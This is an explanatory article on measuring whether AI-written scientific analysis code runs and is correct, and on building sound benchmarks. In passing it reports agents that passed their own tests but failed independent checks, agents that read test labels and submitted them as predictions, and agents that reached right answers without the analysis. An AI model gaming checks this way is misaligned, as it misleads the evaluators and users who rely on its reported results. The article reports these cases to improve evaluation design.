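# Measuring whether AI-written scientific analysis code runs, is correct, and how serious its errors are

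## What counts as success for AI-written analysis code

Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and code to generate new text and code on request, now write many of the programs scientists use to analyze data. People who evaluate these programs want to know how often they run, how often their results are correct, and how serious the errors are. A model can write code that usually runs but often gives wrong results. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026), a study of AI-written physics analyses, warns that treating running code as correct can let errors go unnoticed.

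### From raw file to figure

A scientific analysis workflow is the series of steps that takes a raw data file to a finding. A program loads the data, cleans them (drops faulty readings, converts units, lines up dates), runs a calculation, plots the result, and reports the numbers. The early steps are harder with scientific files than with spreadsheets. Chakroborti, Ding and Wan (2025), in *Toward Automated and Trustworthy Scientific Analysis and Visualization with LLM-Generated Code*, point to formats that nest many variables in a hierarchy, each with its own path, so a request to plot "the temperature data" may not specify which temperature variable to use. Each step uses the previous step's output, so if an early unit conversion is wrong, every later step can run without errors and the final figure will still be wrong.

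The simplest way to get such a program from a model is a single-shot run, in which the model receives the request and a description of the data, then writes the code once with no chance to revise it. An agent is a language model that can also run code, read the output and act again. In the loop that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes, the agent reads the task, makes a plan, opens files, runs commands, looks at the results, and continues until it judges the task complete or its budget runs out. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, files, instructions and limits. *HydroMind* (2026), a study of agents in hydrology, points out that the user sets the harness and that the quality of the agent's claims may depend on it, so a score applies to a model in a particular harness, not to the model alone.

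Many harnesses include self-debugging, in which the harness sends a crashed script's error message back to the model and asks for a corrected version. In *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, Zhou, Qian and Leung (2026) give the model the original request, its failed script and the error message, for up to three rounds. A script that finishes with a wrong answer produces no error message, so it doesn't trigger this loop. Agents can write their own tests to catch such errors, but the tests don't always catch them. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which covers engineering simulation code, records agents whose work passed their own checks but failed the independent evaluation.

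### One average, four outcomes

Computing the mean temperature of a region is about as small as a real analysis gets. *Compare weighted and unweighted mean temperature*, Hauser's tutorial for the Python library xarray, does this with two years of air temperatures over North America and the adjacent oceans. The data file holds a grid of 25 latitudes, from 75°N to 15°N, by 53 longitudes, with a reading in kelvin every six hours. The script loads the file, subtracts 273.15 to convert to Celsius, averages each day's readings, averages over the map, and plots the daily series.

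The averaging over the map is the step that goes wrong most quietly. The grid has equal steps in degrees, but lines of longitude converge towards the pole, so the northern cells are smaller. On a sphere of radius R, a cell centred on latitude φ, with height Δφ and width Δλ, has the area

R² Δλ [sin(φ + Δφ/2) − sin(φ − Δφ/2)] = 2R² Δλ sin(Δφ/2) cos φ

Everything in front of cos φ is the same for every cell and cancels, which leaves the area-weighted mean as

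mean = Σ Tᵢ cos φᵢ / Σ cos φᵢ

with the sums running over all cells. The weight is 0.26 at 75°N and 0.97 at 15°N, so a cell in the top row covers a little over a quarter of the area of one in the bottom row. For 1 January 2013 the weighted mean comes to 6.1 °C. The University at Albany teaches its students that an average over cells of unequal size is not scientifically valid without such weights.

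Suppose a researcher asks a model for this series as a table and a figure. Zhou and colleagues, who tested models on river and land-water analyses at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, sort every run into one of four outcomes. Even a run for this small average can have any of the four.

A run is a crash if Python stops with an error message, for example because the script looks for a variable named "temperature" in a file where it is named "air". Zhou and colleagues also count a run as a crash if it reaches its last line without producing every required output, for instance if it writes the table but omits the figure. This convention seems sensible, since a missing figure is about as easy to notice as an error message.

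If the script skips the subtraction but still labels the axis in Celsius, it will give about 279 °C for New Year's Day. This is an obvious failure because the run finishes but any specialist would reject the output on sight. Real failures can have more obscure causes and still be just as easy to spot. In one run by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, an error in clipping the map gave five of six river basins identical precipitation, so the Amazon basin had the same value as the Orange River basin in southern Africa.

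Another script gets everything right except the area weights. It calls the library's plain mean over latitude and longitude, runs without an error, and plots a believable seasonal cycle at believable temperatures. But the temperatures are too low, because small Arctic cells count as much as large tropical ones. This is a silent failure, a run that finishes with plausible but wrong output and gives no warning. Its cause is a methodological error, a wrong scientific choice in code that runs perfectly. Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, list the unweighted mean among the silent failures to expect from AI agents in the Earth sciences, along with wrong conversion factors, averages that include the codes for missing data, and requests for negative longitudes on a grid that runs from 0 to 360. One of their own systems had the longitude error for about fourteen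 months and answered queries about the Western Hemisphere with plausible temperatures from the wrong continent.

Leaving out area weights can be an obvious failure or a silent one, depending on what the script reports and partly on who reads the output. *Critical Role of Area Weighting on Estimated Long-Term Global Warming* (2024) computed global temperature with and without the weights from one climate model's run for 1850 to 2300. Without them, the average was 8.2 °C too cold, which a climatologist would notice. The warming trend was 0.330 °C per decade instead of 0.276, about 20% too high, an error hardly anyone would notice by looking. Some errors are hard even for a specialist to spot. In a run that Zhou and colleagues graded, GPT-5 drew a polished water-balance figure but did not weight coastal cells by the fraction of land in them, and its basin averages were within 1–2% of the right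 values.

The fourth outcome is a correct result, which in practice means an output that a grader accepts. The grader may be a script, another model or a person, and usually compares the output with a reference result, an answer that experts have prepared and approved beforehand. This comparison tests the method only indirectly. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe an agent that found the correct file of cell areas for an ocean model with an irregular mesh but weighted by the cosine of latitude instead. The result was acceptable only by luck, because of the shape of that mesh. A grader can also reject a valid result. If the request specifies cosine weights and the script uses the full cell areas from the formula above, the resulting mean matches the cosine-weighted mean up to rounding. This is a benign deviation, a departure from the instructions that does not materially affect the validity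 of the result, but a grader that requires identical digits could still fail it.

### Three percentages for the same hundred scripts

A run is one attempt by one model at one task, and three rates summarize the outcomes of many runs. The execution success rate, E, is the share of all runs that are completed, meaning the code finishes without an error and writes the required output files. The task success rate, S, is the share of all runs whose output meets the stated correctness criterion. Conditional correctness, C, is the share of completed runs whose output meets that criterion.

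A run that crashes counts as a failure in S, a rule that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ScienceAgentBench*, also apply. Every correct run is therefore a completed run as well, and the share of correct runs among all runs is the share that complete times the share of those that are correct:

S = E × C

S can never exceed E, and C has no value when nothing completes.

Suppose a model writes 100 scripts, of which 80 finish and 40 are correct.

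| Measure | What it answers | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution success rate, E | How often does the code run? | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Task success rate, S | How often does a request end in a correct result? | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Conditional correctness, C | How often is a finished result correct? | 40 / 80 | 50% |

A vendor could advertise 80% success for these hundred scripts, a sceptic could put it at 40%, and a user could find that half of the finished scripts were right, and all three would be accurate. Someone deciding whether to adopt the tool mostly needs S, while someone who already has a finished figure needs C, because their script has already run without crashing.

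S alone can also hide an important practical difference. Suppose one model finishes 50 out of 100 scripts, another finishes 90, and each gets 45 right. S is 45% for both, but the first model leaves 5 wrong results for somebody to catch and the second leaves 45. Readers can calculate this rate of wrong results, E − S, from any two of the three rates.

None of these rates separates obvious wrong results from silent ones. If 10 of the 40 wrong results in the hundred-script example are obvious and the user discards them, 70 plausible results remain, of which 30 (43%) are wrong. Of the 168 single-shot scripts that Zhou and colleagues collected from six models writing ordinary Python, 111 crashed, 21 failed obviously, 27 failed silently and 9 were correct. E is then 34%, S is 5% and C is 16%. Of the 36 results that looked believable, 27 (75%) were wrong, so judging results by appearance can mislead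 badly. These percentages are a poor guide to how a good agent performs at the end of 2026, because the models could not run anything before answering and newer models have since overtaken the strongest of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.

E and C can also move in opposite directions, so E alone can overstate an improvement. Chakroborti and colleagues took short, vague requests and added the exact location of the relevant variables in the data file. With all five of the open models they tested, more scripts ran without errors, but the share of correct outputs rose only marginally. This makes sense because a correct path helps a script open the data but doesn't determine what the script should compute from them. If ten of the crashed scripts in the hundred-script example now ran, and two of those were correct, E would rise from 80% to 90% and S from 40% to 42%, but C would fall from 50% to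 47%.

### Why tests of short functions are not enough

These measures come from general tests of programming. Researchers used to score generated code by how closely its text matched a reference answer, which works badly because many different programs do the same job. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that wrong programs often scored higher on similarity than right ones. They instead counted the programs that passed unit tests, small checks that run a function on a known input and compare its output with the known answer. Their test set, HumanEval, has 164 short Python functions with an average of 7.7 unit tests each, and their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, measured 96.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with up to four rounds of repair, and HumanEval no longer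 distinguishes between strong models.

When a function returns the wrong value, a unit test raises an error, so in Arimbur's experiment a wrong answer went back to the model for repair just as a crash did. Most analysis code, including the unweighted mean, raises no error when its result is wrong. Somebody could write a unit test for the mean, using a grid of two cells and a known answer, and *SciCodePile* (2026) tests scientific code in roughly this way. It covers only self-contained Python functions, an admitted simplification of real workflows that makes automatic grading reliable. But whoever writes the test must already know that the mean needs weights, and in an open-ended analysis, choosing the method is part of the task. Even for a regional mean, somebody has to decide where the region ends and whether to include the sea, and two competent scientists may decide differently.

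Requests for analysis code often leave out knowledge needed to write it correctly. *Plausible but Wrong* (2026) gave astrophysics tasks to GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, which scored 0.15 without background material from the field and 0.85 with all of it. Without the material, the main failure was a plausible but wrong computation rather than a crash. The data can also be misleading. Kuznetsov and colleagues report precipitation files whose declared unit did not match the numbers, and only a comment in someone's code recorded the conversion in use.

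A scientific conclusion has no unit test. In another incident from the same group, an automated pipeline subtracted a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with a model) from a climate model's projection of the future and presented the difference as climate change. The difference also contained the climate model's persistent bias, which showed up as extra warming and accounted for most of an apparent regional drying. Both datasets were sound and the subtraction was arithmetically correct, so a test of the subtraction function would have passed. An outside reviewer caught the error.

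## Choosing the tasks and the reference answers

No unit test can check a scientific conclusion, so measuring AI-written analysis starts with finding tasks whose answers someone can vouch for. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a rule for scoring them. The more realistic a task is, the more disputable its answer tends to be, so every source of tasks lacks some realism or some certainty about the answers.

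### Where tasks come from

Tasks can come from published research that includes its code and data. Chen and colleagues built ScienceAgentBench this way, taking 102 tasks from 44 peer-reviewed papers in bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geographical information science and psychology. Graduate students picked a self-contained piece of code from a paper's repository, prepared its data, adapted the program to that data, wrote a script to check the output, and finally wrote the instruction. Nine specialists reviewed the tasks, and their comments led to changes in 41 instructions and the removal of three tasks. The students then reran one another's programs and dropped one more task because its result varied too much from run to run. Tasks from this source are useful because a scientist needed the analysis and a working program for it exists. However, the code is public, so a model may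 have seen it in training.

Adapting one program took a trained annotator at least two and a half to three hours. *POSEIDON* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated the work and produced 97,659 tasks from 7,110 public repositories, mainly as training material. A language model rewrites the research code as a single script and turns it into tasks. An agent may have to reproduce the whole analysis, carry out one part of it, fill in a missing function, or find a planted error in code that still runs, which is the closest of the four to catching a silent failure.

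Requests that scientists actually typed are more realistic than tasks adapted from papers. For *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 200 sessions at random from about 18,000 on K-Dense Web, a commercial service that runs scientific agents. They kept 178 and used only the user's first message from each, word for word, with its attachments. Seventy percent of these messages came with files. The median message was 96 bytes (about a line) in the shortest quarter and 6,217 bytes (a couple of pages) in the longest.

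No checked answers exist for such requests, so three language models graded every run from 0 to 10 on eight dimensions, such as scientific accuracy and data handling. They opened the output files and read the final message. A score of 8 means that a specialist would accept the work with minor edits. The three judges ranked nine models in almost the same order, but their average scores differed by a point, and no human scored any runs to show which judge was most accurate. K-Bench can therefore rank systems on realistic work, but it can't reliably measure what share of their results are correct.

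Brueckner and colleagues also excluded the 22 sessions that at least one model refused, and they discarded all follow-up messages, in which a user might have clarified a vague request. The requests come from one company's users and are private, so outsiders can't run a new model on them.

Tasks can also come from repairs that researchers have already made to their field's software. *AInsteinBench* (2025), from ByteDance and Princeton University, takes tasks from changes that maintainers accepted into scientific codebases such as PySCF, for quantum chemistry, and OpenMM, for molecular dynamics. Each change must fix a definite scientific or numerical bug and come with tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. The tests run in a software environment rebuilt to match the date of the change. The reference answer is therefore a fix that people who know the code adopted for their own use.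 However, maintaining a simulation library differs from analyzing a dataset, and the tests can miss errors that their writers did not anticipate.

When data are simulated, the task's author decides what is true. For *GeneBench-Pro*, Li and Ho (2026) generated messy genetic and clinical datasets with a known causal structure for 129 problems. They object to real datasets because a long analysis contains many defensible choices. Suppose an analysis has six decision points, the median in GeneBench-Pro, and at each one a competent analyst has a 10% chance of making a reasonable choice that changes the answer and that the task's author didn't allow for. Only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of competent analysts would then match the reference answer. With 13 decision points, the most in any GeneBench-Pro problem, the figure would be 25%. Such a benchmark would look very hard, but much of the difficulty would come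 from disagreement among analysts who had all made reasonable choices.

Even with simulated data, the reference answer needs care, because the value used to generate the data can differ from the correct estimate. If a simulated coin has a 60% chance of heads and 100 tosses give 57 heads, the correct estimate from those tosses is 57%, and an agent that reports 57% shouldn't fail. Li and Ho therefore grade against the value that the correct method recovers from the data the agent can see. They also run plausible but wrong analyses on the data and check that the results fall clearly outside the accepted range.

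In one of their problems, an agent receives five tables from a fictional screening program and has to estimate the risk that a couple conceives a child with a recessive disease after one partner has tested negative. The risk is the chance that this partner is a carrier after all, times the chance that the other partner is a carrier, times ¼. The correct answer is 0.00277. An agent gets it wrong if it counts signals that only resemble a gene deletion, pools the test's sensitivity across ancestry groups although the test misses more carriers in one of them, or averages over only the partners who were tested.

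Simulating the data moves some of the risk of error to the simulator. Outside specialists reviewed 84 candidate problems, and Li and Ho withdrew two of them because of fatal faults. In a third problem, a reviewer traced an implausibly low correlation between the genetic scores of children and parents to a faulty formula in the simulator. In a fourth, the reference program implemented a standard method incorrectly. Li and Ho corrected these last two problems, but 47 of the 129 problems had no outside review. Simulated data also contain only the irregularities that their author thought of.

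### How much the instruction should settle

An instruction can specify too little or too much, as the regional mean temperature from the previous section shows. "Compute the mean temperature of North America" doesn't define the region's border, so an agent that chooses a different reasonable border from the reference fails, and the score partly measures guessing. If the instruction lists every step, down to weighting by the cosine of latitude, the score measures whether a model can transcribe sentences into Python. A better instruction specifies the border, which is a convention nobody can deduce, but leaves out the weights, because anyone who understands the grid can work out that the mean needs them.

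Li and Ho call this kind of instruction a minimum viable prompt. It defines the quantity wanted and gives brief background but prescribes no procedure, so the data must rule out all but one reasonable-looking approach. Where an analyst must choose a quality threshold, nearby values must lead to the same grade. A task can also be too forgiving. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) points out that an agent can make fundamental errors and still pass if the final number barely depends on the method.

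Reviewers found open choices that Li and Ho had missed. For a cancer problem, Li and Ho added a phrase to the prompt clarifying that only one mechanism of gene activation counted. For a problem about mixed ancestry, they let the grader accept a second valid estimate. For a problem about which parental copy of a gene is active, they rebuilt the data to include the evidence needed to decide. Adding to the prompt is probably the easiest fix, but it can take a decision away from the agent.

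Some POSEIDON tasks mostly require the agent to transcribe instructions into code. In one, an agent estimates from a virus's proteins whether the virus infects humans. The instruction gives the length of the protein fragments to compare, the smoothing constant, the formula for each probability, the exponent that rescales it, and both cut-offs, which leaves hardly any scientific choices to the agent. This level of detail suits training, where a script has to check the answers, but a high score on such tasks would be evidence of careful coding and not of scientific judgment.

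In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a useful rule for writing instructions. An instruction can omit anything an agent can discover by opening the files, such as column names, but it should state choices of method, thresholds and adjustments that the files don't reveal. By the same logic, *AInsteinBench* adds the names and inputs of new functions to its instructions, since an agent couldn't guess which names the tests will use.

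I think the rule needs an exception for tests of judgment, because a good analyst makes some adjustments without being told.

One question in BixBench, a set of 205 bioinformatics tasks, requires comparing gene activity between patients and controls. The reference program also adjusts for sex, which the instruction doesn't mention. Leaving this out of the instruction is a fair test only if specialists regard the adjustment as standard for such data, so a specialist has to decide.

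### Right answers without the analysis

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score is evidence of skill at analysis only if an agent needs that skill to earn it. An agent may instead reproduce code it saw in training, use test labels in the data folder, or find the expected output among the files. An exposed answer distorts the score only if the agent uses it and the grader gives credit for the result. The distortion is the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it.

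Chen and colleagues noticed agents reading a test set's labels and submitting them as predictions without training any model, so they replaced the labels with dummy values such as −1 and kept the real ones for the grader. They also removed five random data points from each test set to guard against memorized code. A program recalled from training may load the standard public copy of the dataset, and it then fails because its output doesn't line up with the reference. They skipped this step where it would have damaged the data, for example by leaving holes in a map.

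Answer files should be stored apart from the files the agent can use. The agent should work in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that holds only the task's files, and the grader should run where the agent can't reach it. Cutting off internet access, as Zhang and colleagues did, keeps the agent from looking up the published solution. Some benchmark developers also keep tasks secret, which protects the answers but stops outsiders from finding faults in the tasks. Li and Ho released 10 problems, gave 50 to an outside testing firm and held back the other 69.

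A model may also produce the right answer from its training rather than from the data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, studied multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record gene activity cell by cell. Agents running on three Claude models answered correctly 95% of the time with the data and 83% without it. Zhang and Li then edited the files to make two new versions, one with the evidence for the right answer removed and one with it reversed so that a different option became correct. In one run, the agent found that the gene in question was missing from the data, chose it anyway as the only option left, and received full marks. Only 41% of runs got the original question right, reacted when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed.

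In ten of the tasks, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. Accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, which is near chance, while accuracy with the data barely changed. Hiding names therefore works well when the names give away the answer, and running the agent without the data is an easy way to check whether they do. These results come from 18 questions. The problem is probably smaller for tasks that require a precise number, because multiple choice lets an agent eliminate options.

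Many of the questions were unsuitable. Zhang and Li started with 193 but could settle only 22 by computing a reference statistic from the supplied data, and for four of those 22 the data didn't support the official answer.

### Checking the reference program

For a POSEIDON task to qualify, all its data files must exist, and the reference program must run in the sandbox and reproduce the reference answer exactly. The instruction must make the required output clear, and the program must compute that and nothing else. The evaluation script must accept the reference answer and reject representative wrong ones. The computation must also make scientific sense, which is the hardest condition to check automatically because a program that omits the area weights will still reproduce its own wrong mean.

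A language model first checks each task against these criteria and sends faulty ones back for up to three rounds of revision. Zhang and colleagues then had researchers with doctorates or equivalent experience audit a sample of 600 tasks. Three researchers reviewed each task, at least one of them from the relevant discipline. They ran the reference program two separate times and tested whether the evaluation script rejected at least two wrong outputs, including a plausible one where possible. Of the 600 tasks, 573 (95.5%) passed every check. If the rest of the collection is similar, roughly 4,400 of its tasks are faulty or cannot be verified. That may be tolerable in training data, but in a benchmark of 100 tasks the same rate would put the scores on four or five tasks in doubt.

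### Defects that survive expert review

Expert review misses faults that appear only when someone compares the parts of a task. Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard to make that comparison. It gives a language model the instruction, the reference program, the evaluation script and the computing environment's configuration. The model identifies what the instruction requires and traces the reference program and evaluation script against those requirements. It also looks for missing information and software problems, then merges findings that a single fix would resolve. Each finding cites the relevant lines and includes a severity level and the model's estimate of how likely the defect is to be real. A person then decides whether to accept the finding.

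BenchGuard sorts defects into four categories. On ScienceAgentBench it turned up 12 that the benchmark's creators confirmed, in tasks that specialists had already reviewed:

| Category | Typical defects | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Wrong method, wrong data, wrong output format | 4 |
| Evaluation | Checks the wrong thing, rejects valid alternatives, wrong tolerance | 1 |
| Instruction | Missing information, contradictions, impossible requests | 7 |
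| Environment | Missing packages, wrong file paths, too few resources | 0 |

In one of the 12, the instruction is to analyze ecg_1000hz.csv, but the reference program reads bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv. An agent that follows the instruction will either find no such file or analyze a different recording from the one used for the reference answer, but an agent that ignores it and opens the other file could pass. Tu and colleagues propose changing the filename in the instruction to match the file that comes with the task.

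Another task requires a ranked list of drugs with one SMILES string per line. SMILES represents a molecule as text, so the antiviral drug foscarnet can be written as OC(=O)P(=O)(O)O. The evaluation script searches the list for the word "Foscarnet", so a correct list in the required format fails, while a list of plain names can pass even though it breaks the instruction. Changing the script to compare SMILES strings, or the instruction to require names, would fix this.

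Each document in these two tasks looks reasonable on its own, which may be why several rounds of review missed the conflict. Tu and colleagues suspect that authors who know their own solution stop noticing what they have left out. At ScienceAgentBench, the program was written first and the instruction last, which would make such omissions more likely.

Recovering the 12 defects is weak evidence of how many BenchGuard misses, because the list of 12 came from BenchGuard's own audits and leaves out any defect those audits missed. The best single model found 10 of the 12 from the four artifacts alone, and five models together found all 12 once they could also see programs that agents had written.

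BixBench offers a fairer test because independent experts had already revised 17 tasks in a 50-task subset. Tu and colleagues split those revisions into 24 issues. Five models together matched 20 of them (83.3%), and the best single model matched 13 (54.2%). The full audit cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes.

The 83.3% depends on which language model matched the findings to the issues. The one used counted 20 matches, while two others in the same role counted 19 and 17. Of the 24 issues, 21 were underspecified instructions, so the figure is weak evidence of how well BenchGuard detects wrong reference programs or faulty evaluation scripts. The experts' list was also incomplete. All five models found that one reference program silently drops two samples, which the experts hadn't flagged.

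Recall also doesn't account for false alarms. The five models produced 383 findings, including many duplicates, and 272 of them matched no expert revision. When Tu and colleagues sorted these 272, they found 24 strong candidates for real defects, across five tasks. Most of the others were complaints about grading with no demonstrated effect, or objections to defensible choices of method. Sorting took under an hour, so it adds little work to the audit, but the audit only produces a list of suspected defects for a person to check and can't certify that a task is sound.

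### A checklist for accepting a task

- A specialist confirms that a working scientist would want this analysis.
- The instruction states the input files, units and output format, and every choice that neither the data nor standard practice can settle.
- A second specialist, who hasn't seen the reference program, reaches an accepted answer from the instruction and the data.
- The reference program reads the files that the instruction names, computes the quantity that it requires, and gives the same answer in two separate runs.
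- The grader accepts the reference answer and defensible alternatives, and rejects at least two wrong answers, including a plausible one.
- The agent can't reach the test labels, the reference answer or the grader.
- A model without the data does no better than chance.
- Somebody has compared all four artifacts with one another, with or without a tool such as BenchGuard, and a person has ruled on every suspected defect.

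## Measuring how often the code runs

Once the tasks are sound, an evaluator can measure the execution success rate, E. Nobody has to know the right answer, because the computer detects crashes. But E also depends on which libraries the evaluator installs, how long a script may run and what counts as a crash, and these choices can change it by tens of percentage points.

The evaluator first sets up a fixed software environment, then isolates the run, limits its time and memory, executes the script, checks that the required files exist and open properly, and logs the first error.

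### The environment

Evaluators usually run each script in a container, a packaged operating system with a chosen set of software, and start every run from a fresh copy so that nothing left behind by one script can help the next. In *From Discussion to Execution*, Ayon, Wardat and Ahmed (2026) build a separate environment for every script, using the packages and Python version that the model predicts the script will need. They then record the printed output, the error messages and the exit code, which is zero when a program ends normally.

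Installing the common scientific packages beforehand tests whether a model can write code for a machine that is already set up. Installing only the packages the model lists also tests whether somebody else could run the code. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues, 2025) used the second design. Three coding agents wrote 300 projects, and each project was tested on a machine reset to the same 91 packages plus whatever the agent had declared. Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) ran, including 107 of the 120 Python projects (89.2%). Missing packages explain only 10 of the 95 failures, so preinstalling everything would have raised the overall rate to 71.7% at most. However, the prompts asked for a complete package list, and missing packages would probably cause more failures without that request.

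Library versions also need to stay fixed. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 general command-line tasks for agents, and found defects in 28. In 43% of those 28, something outside the task had changed since its release, such as a package version or a web page. Rerunning the reference program before each round of testing is an easy way to catch such changes, because the tested model can't have caused a crash in that program.

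Isolation usually means no network and a short list of permitted libraries. *CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of economic analyses, ran one set of Python scripts in a read-only container with three libraries. Each test goes ahead only after a probe has tried and failed to reach the hidden answers, the host's passwords and the network. A script that imports any other library crashes, which seems fair here because the instructions to the model list the three it may use.

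### Limits on time, memory and length

A time limit that is too short makes slow programs fail. At Terminal-Bench's default limits, timeouts make up more than half of all failed trials, and about 68% with some harnesses. When Buchanan and colleagues extended the time, a 20-point gap between harnesses running GPT-5.4 closed, so most of the gap came from differences in speed.

Their rule for fixing a limit that is too tight is to measure what the reference program and the grader need and allow at least 1.5 times as much. This lets one known correct program finish, but a valid method that is slower than the reference may still time out. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench instead ran the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then looked for a setting that left the results unchanged. Every task now has eight hours, and frontier models rarely or never time out. This method is better if the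 evaluator has enough computing resources to use it.

Limits on the length of a model's reply can also affect how often its code runs. In the main experiment of CausalVerify, seven models each wrote 100 R scripts, and 426 of the 700 ran. Only 32 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 100 scripts ran, but 55 of its replies had hit the cap of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 43 of those contained no code block at all. Among its 45 complete replies, 25 scripts (56%) ran.

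### Checking the files and logging the error

A script can exit with code zero without producing a usable result. Zhang and colleagues counted an R script as having run if it ended with exit code zero within 60 seconds, but 26 of the 426 scripts that met this test gave no usable effect estimate. If that estimate is a required output, these 26 count as crashes. The share of scripts that run, E, then falls from 60.9% to 57.1%, while conditional correctness, C, rises from 84.5% to 90%. The task success rate, S, is 51.4% either way, which is a good reason to report it alongside E and C.

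The evaluator should check that each output file exists and open it, since a script can leave an empty table or half an image. The valid execution rate in ScienceAgentBench also depends on saved output. But the check should not judge the values in the files. *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) reasonably requires valid model files, but it also requires the training error to go down. GPT-5's success rates of 0.60 to 0.75 on that measure therefore combine whether the code runs with whether it works well.

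The log should include the exit code, the running time, the full error output and the first error, because later messages are often consequences of the first. If the harness allows self-debugging, the log should also include the error from before any repair. One execution per script is usually enough. When Zhang and colleagues reran all 700 R scripts, every script received the same verdict as before, so the variation that matters comes from models writing different scripts on different occasions.

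### Which runs belong in the denominator

The denominator of E should include every run started except those spoiled by a fault in the testing equipment. Timeouts, memory overruns and missing files all count as crashes. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for speeding up scientific programs, replaces a spoiled run with a new one specified in advance, which keeps the number of runs per task equal. It also counts as failures three Claude Opus 5.5 runs that the provider's safety system stopped. This is strict, but it reflects the result for a user, who would have received nothing. *SpecPath* (2026), which tests coding agents, scores the first complete attempt unaffected by an outside fault and reports the runs it excludes.

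Such faults are not always obvious. In *AgentTime* (2026), 14 of 47 submissions failed to build and scored zero because a Python packaging tool rejects files dated before 1980. The programs were not at fault, and all 14 were regraded once the files had a later date. Still, the evaluator should write the rule for excluding runs before seeing any results, since it would otherwise be easy to attribute unwelcome crashes to equipment faults.

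Suppose 100 runs end as follows: 70 complete, 12 stop with an error, 8 time out, 6 finish without a required file, and 4 stop because a server failed.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude only the server failures | 70 / 96 | 73% |
| Exclude timeouts as well | 70 / 88 | 80% |
| Treat missing files as completed runs | 76 / 96 | 79% |
| Exclude timeouts and treat missing files as completed | 76 / 88 | 86% |

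Published rates differ in what they count as a successful run. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) reports that 384 of 450 construction-safety scripts ran (85.3%) and includes timeouts among the 66 crashes. Ayon and colleagues count a program as having run if it ends without a runtime error, whatever it outputs.

### 240 molecular dynamics scripts

*Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan, 2026) tested scripts for LAMMPS, a widely used program that simulates the motion of atoms and has its own command language. Eight models wrote ten scripts for each of three requests: hold an aluminium crystal at room temperature and pressure, heat a nickel crystal from 300 K to 2,500 K, and fire a niobium projectile at a niobium target at 2 km/s.

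Each script could pass through four stages. Normalization removes comments, works out the values of variables and expands loops. Parsing checks the commands against a grammar without running them. The execution stage runs the script in LAMMPS with every simulation cut to ten steps, which saves computing time but misses crashes after the tenth step. The accuracy stage compares the physical settings, such as temperature, cell size and heating rate, with a checklist for the request.

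Many scripts crashed on one command, pair_style, which specifies the forces between atoms. Holbrook and colleagues replaced it with a dummy version in the crashed scripts and ran them again to see whether anything else was wrong. This is useful for diagnosis, but their published execution success rate includes scripts that ran only after the replacement. The table counts those scripts separately.

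| | All 240 scripts | Five models from before 2026 (150 scripts) | Three models from 2026 (90 scripts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the parser | 193 (80%) | 111 (74%) | 82 (91%) |
| Ran as written | 98 (41%) | 48 (32%) | 50 (56%) |
| Ran as written or after the replacement (published execution success rate) | 137 (57%) | 82 (55%) | 55 (61%) |
| Accurate as written | 82 (34%) | 41 (27%) | 41 (46%) |

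The second row is the closest to E, since a user receives the script as written. Dividing the share of scripts that were accurate by the figure in that row gives a C of 84%. Dividing it by the published execution success rate would give 60%, making the scripts that ran look much less trustworthy than they were.

The newer models' code ran far more often, but C was about the same for both groups, at 85% for the older models and 82% for the newer ones. On these figures, the whole gain in accuracy came from fewer crashes. The comparison is a little uncertain because specialists checked the older models' scripts by hand, while the newer models' scripts were graded only with an automatic checklist, and Holbrook and colleagues consider automatic checking unreliable for this language.

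Task difficulty mattered more than the age of the model. For the aluminium crystal, 61 of 80 scripts ran as written and 58 were accurate. For the projectile, 11 ran and only one, from GPT-5, was accurate. One repeated mistake can also make most or all of a model's scripts fail. None of Claude Opus 4's ten nickel scripts ran as written, but all ten ran after the replacement. Of GPT-5.4's 30 scripts, 24 passed the parser but only 8 ran, largely because the model kept putting one command before the line that defines the simulation box. The parser missed this because it doesn't check the order of commands.

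The parser may also make E slightly too low. Its grammar covers only part of the LAMMPS language, so it may reject valid scripts. The 47 scripts that failed normalization or parsing were never run in LAMMPS, and any valid ones among them count as failures.

Holbrook and colleagues also gave the automated stages to two agents as a tool, and each agent wrote one script for each of the three requests. All six scripts ran, and five were accurate. In the sixth, the simulated system was 3.3 times too large in each direction, which only a person noticed. Six scripts are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that scripts written by an agent with a good checking tool may seldom crash, even on the projectile.

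### NS-Copilot and its missing timeouts

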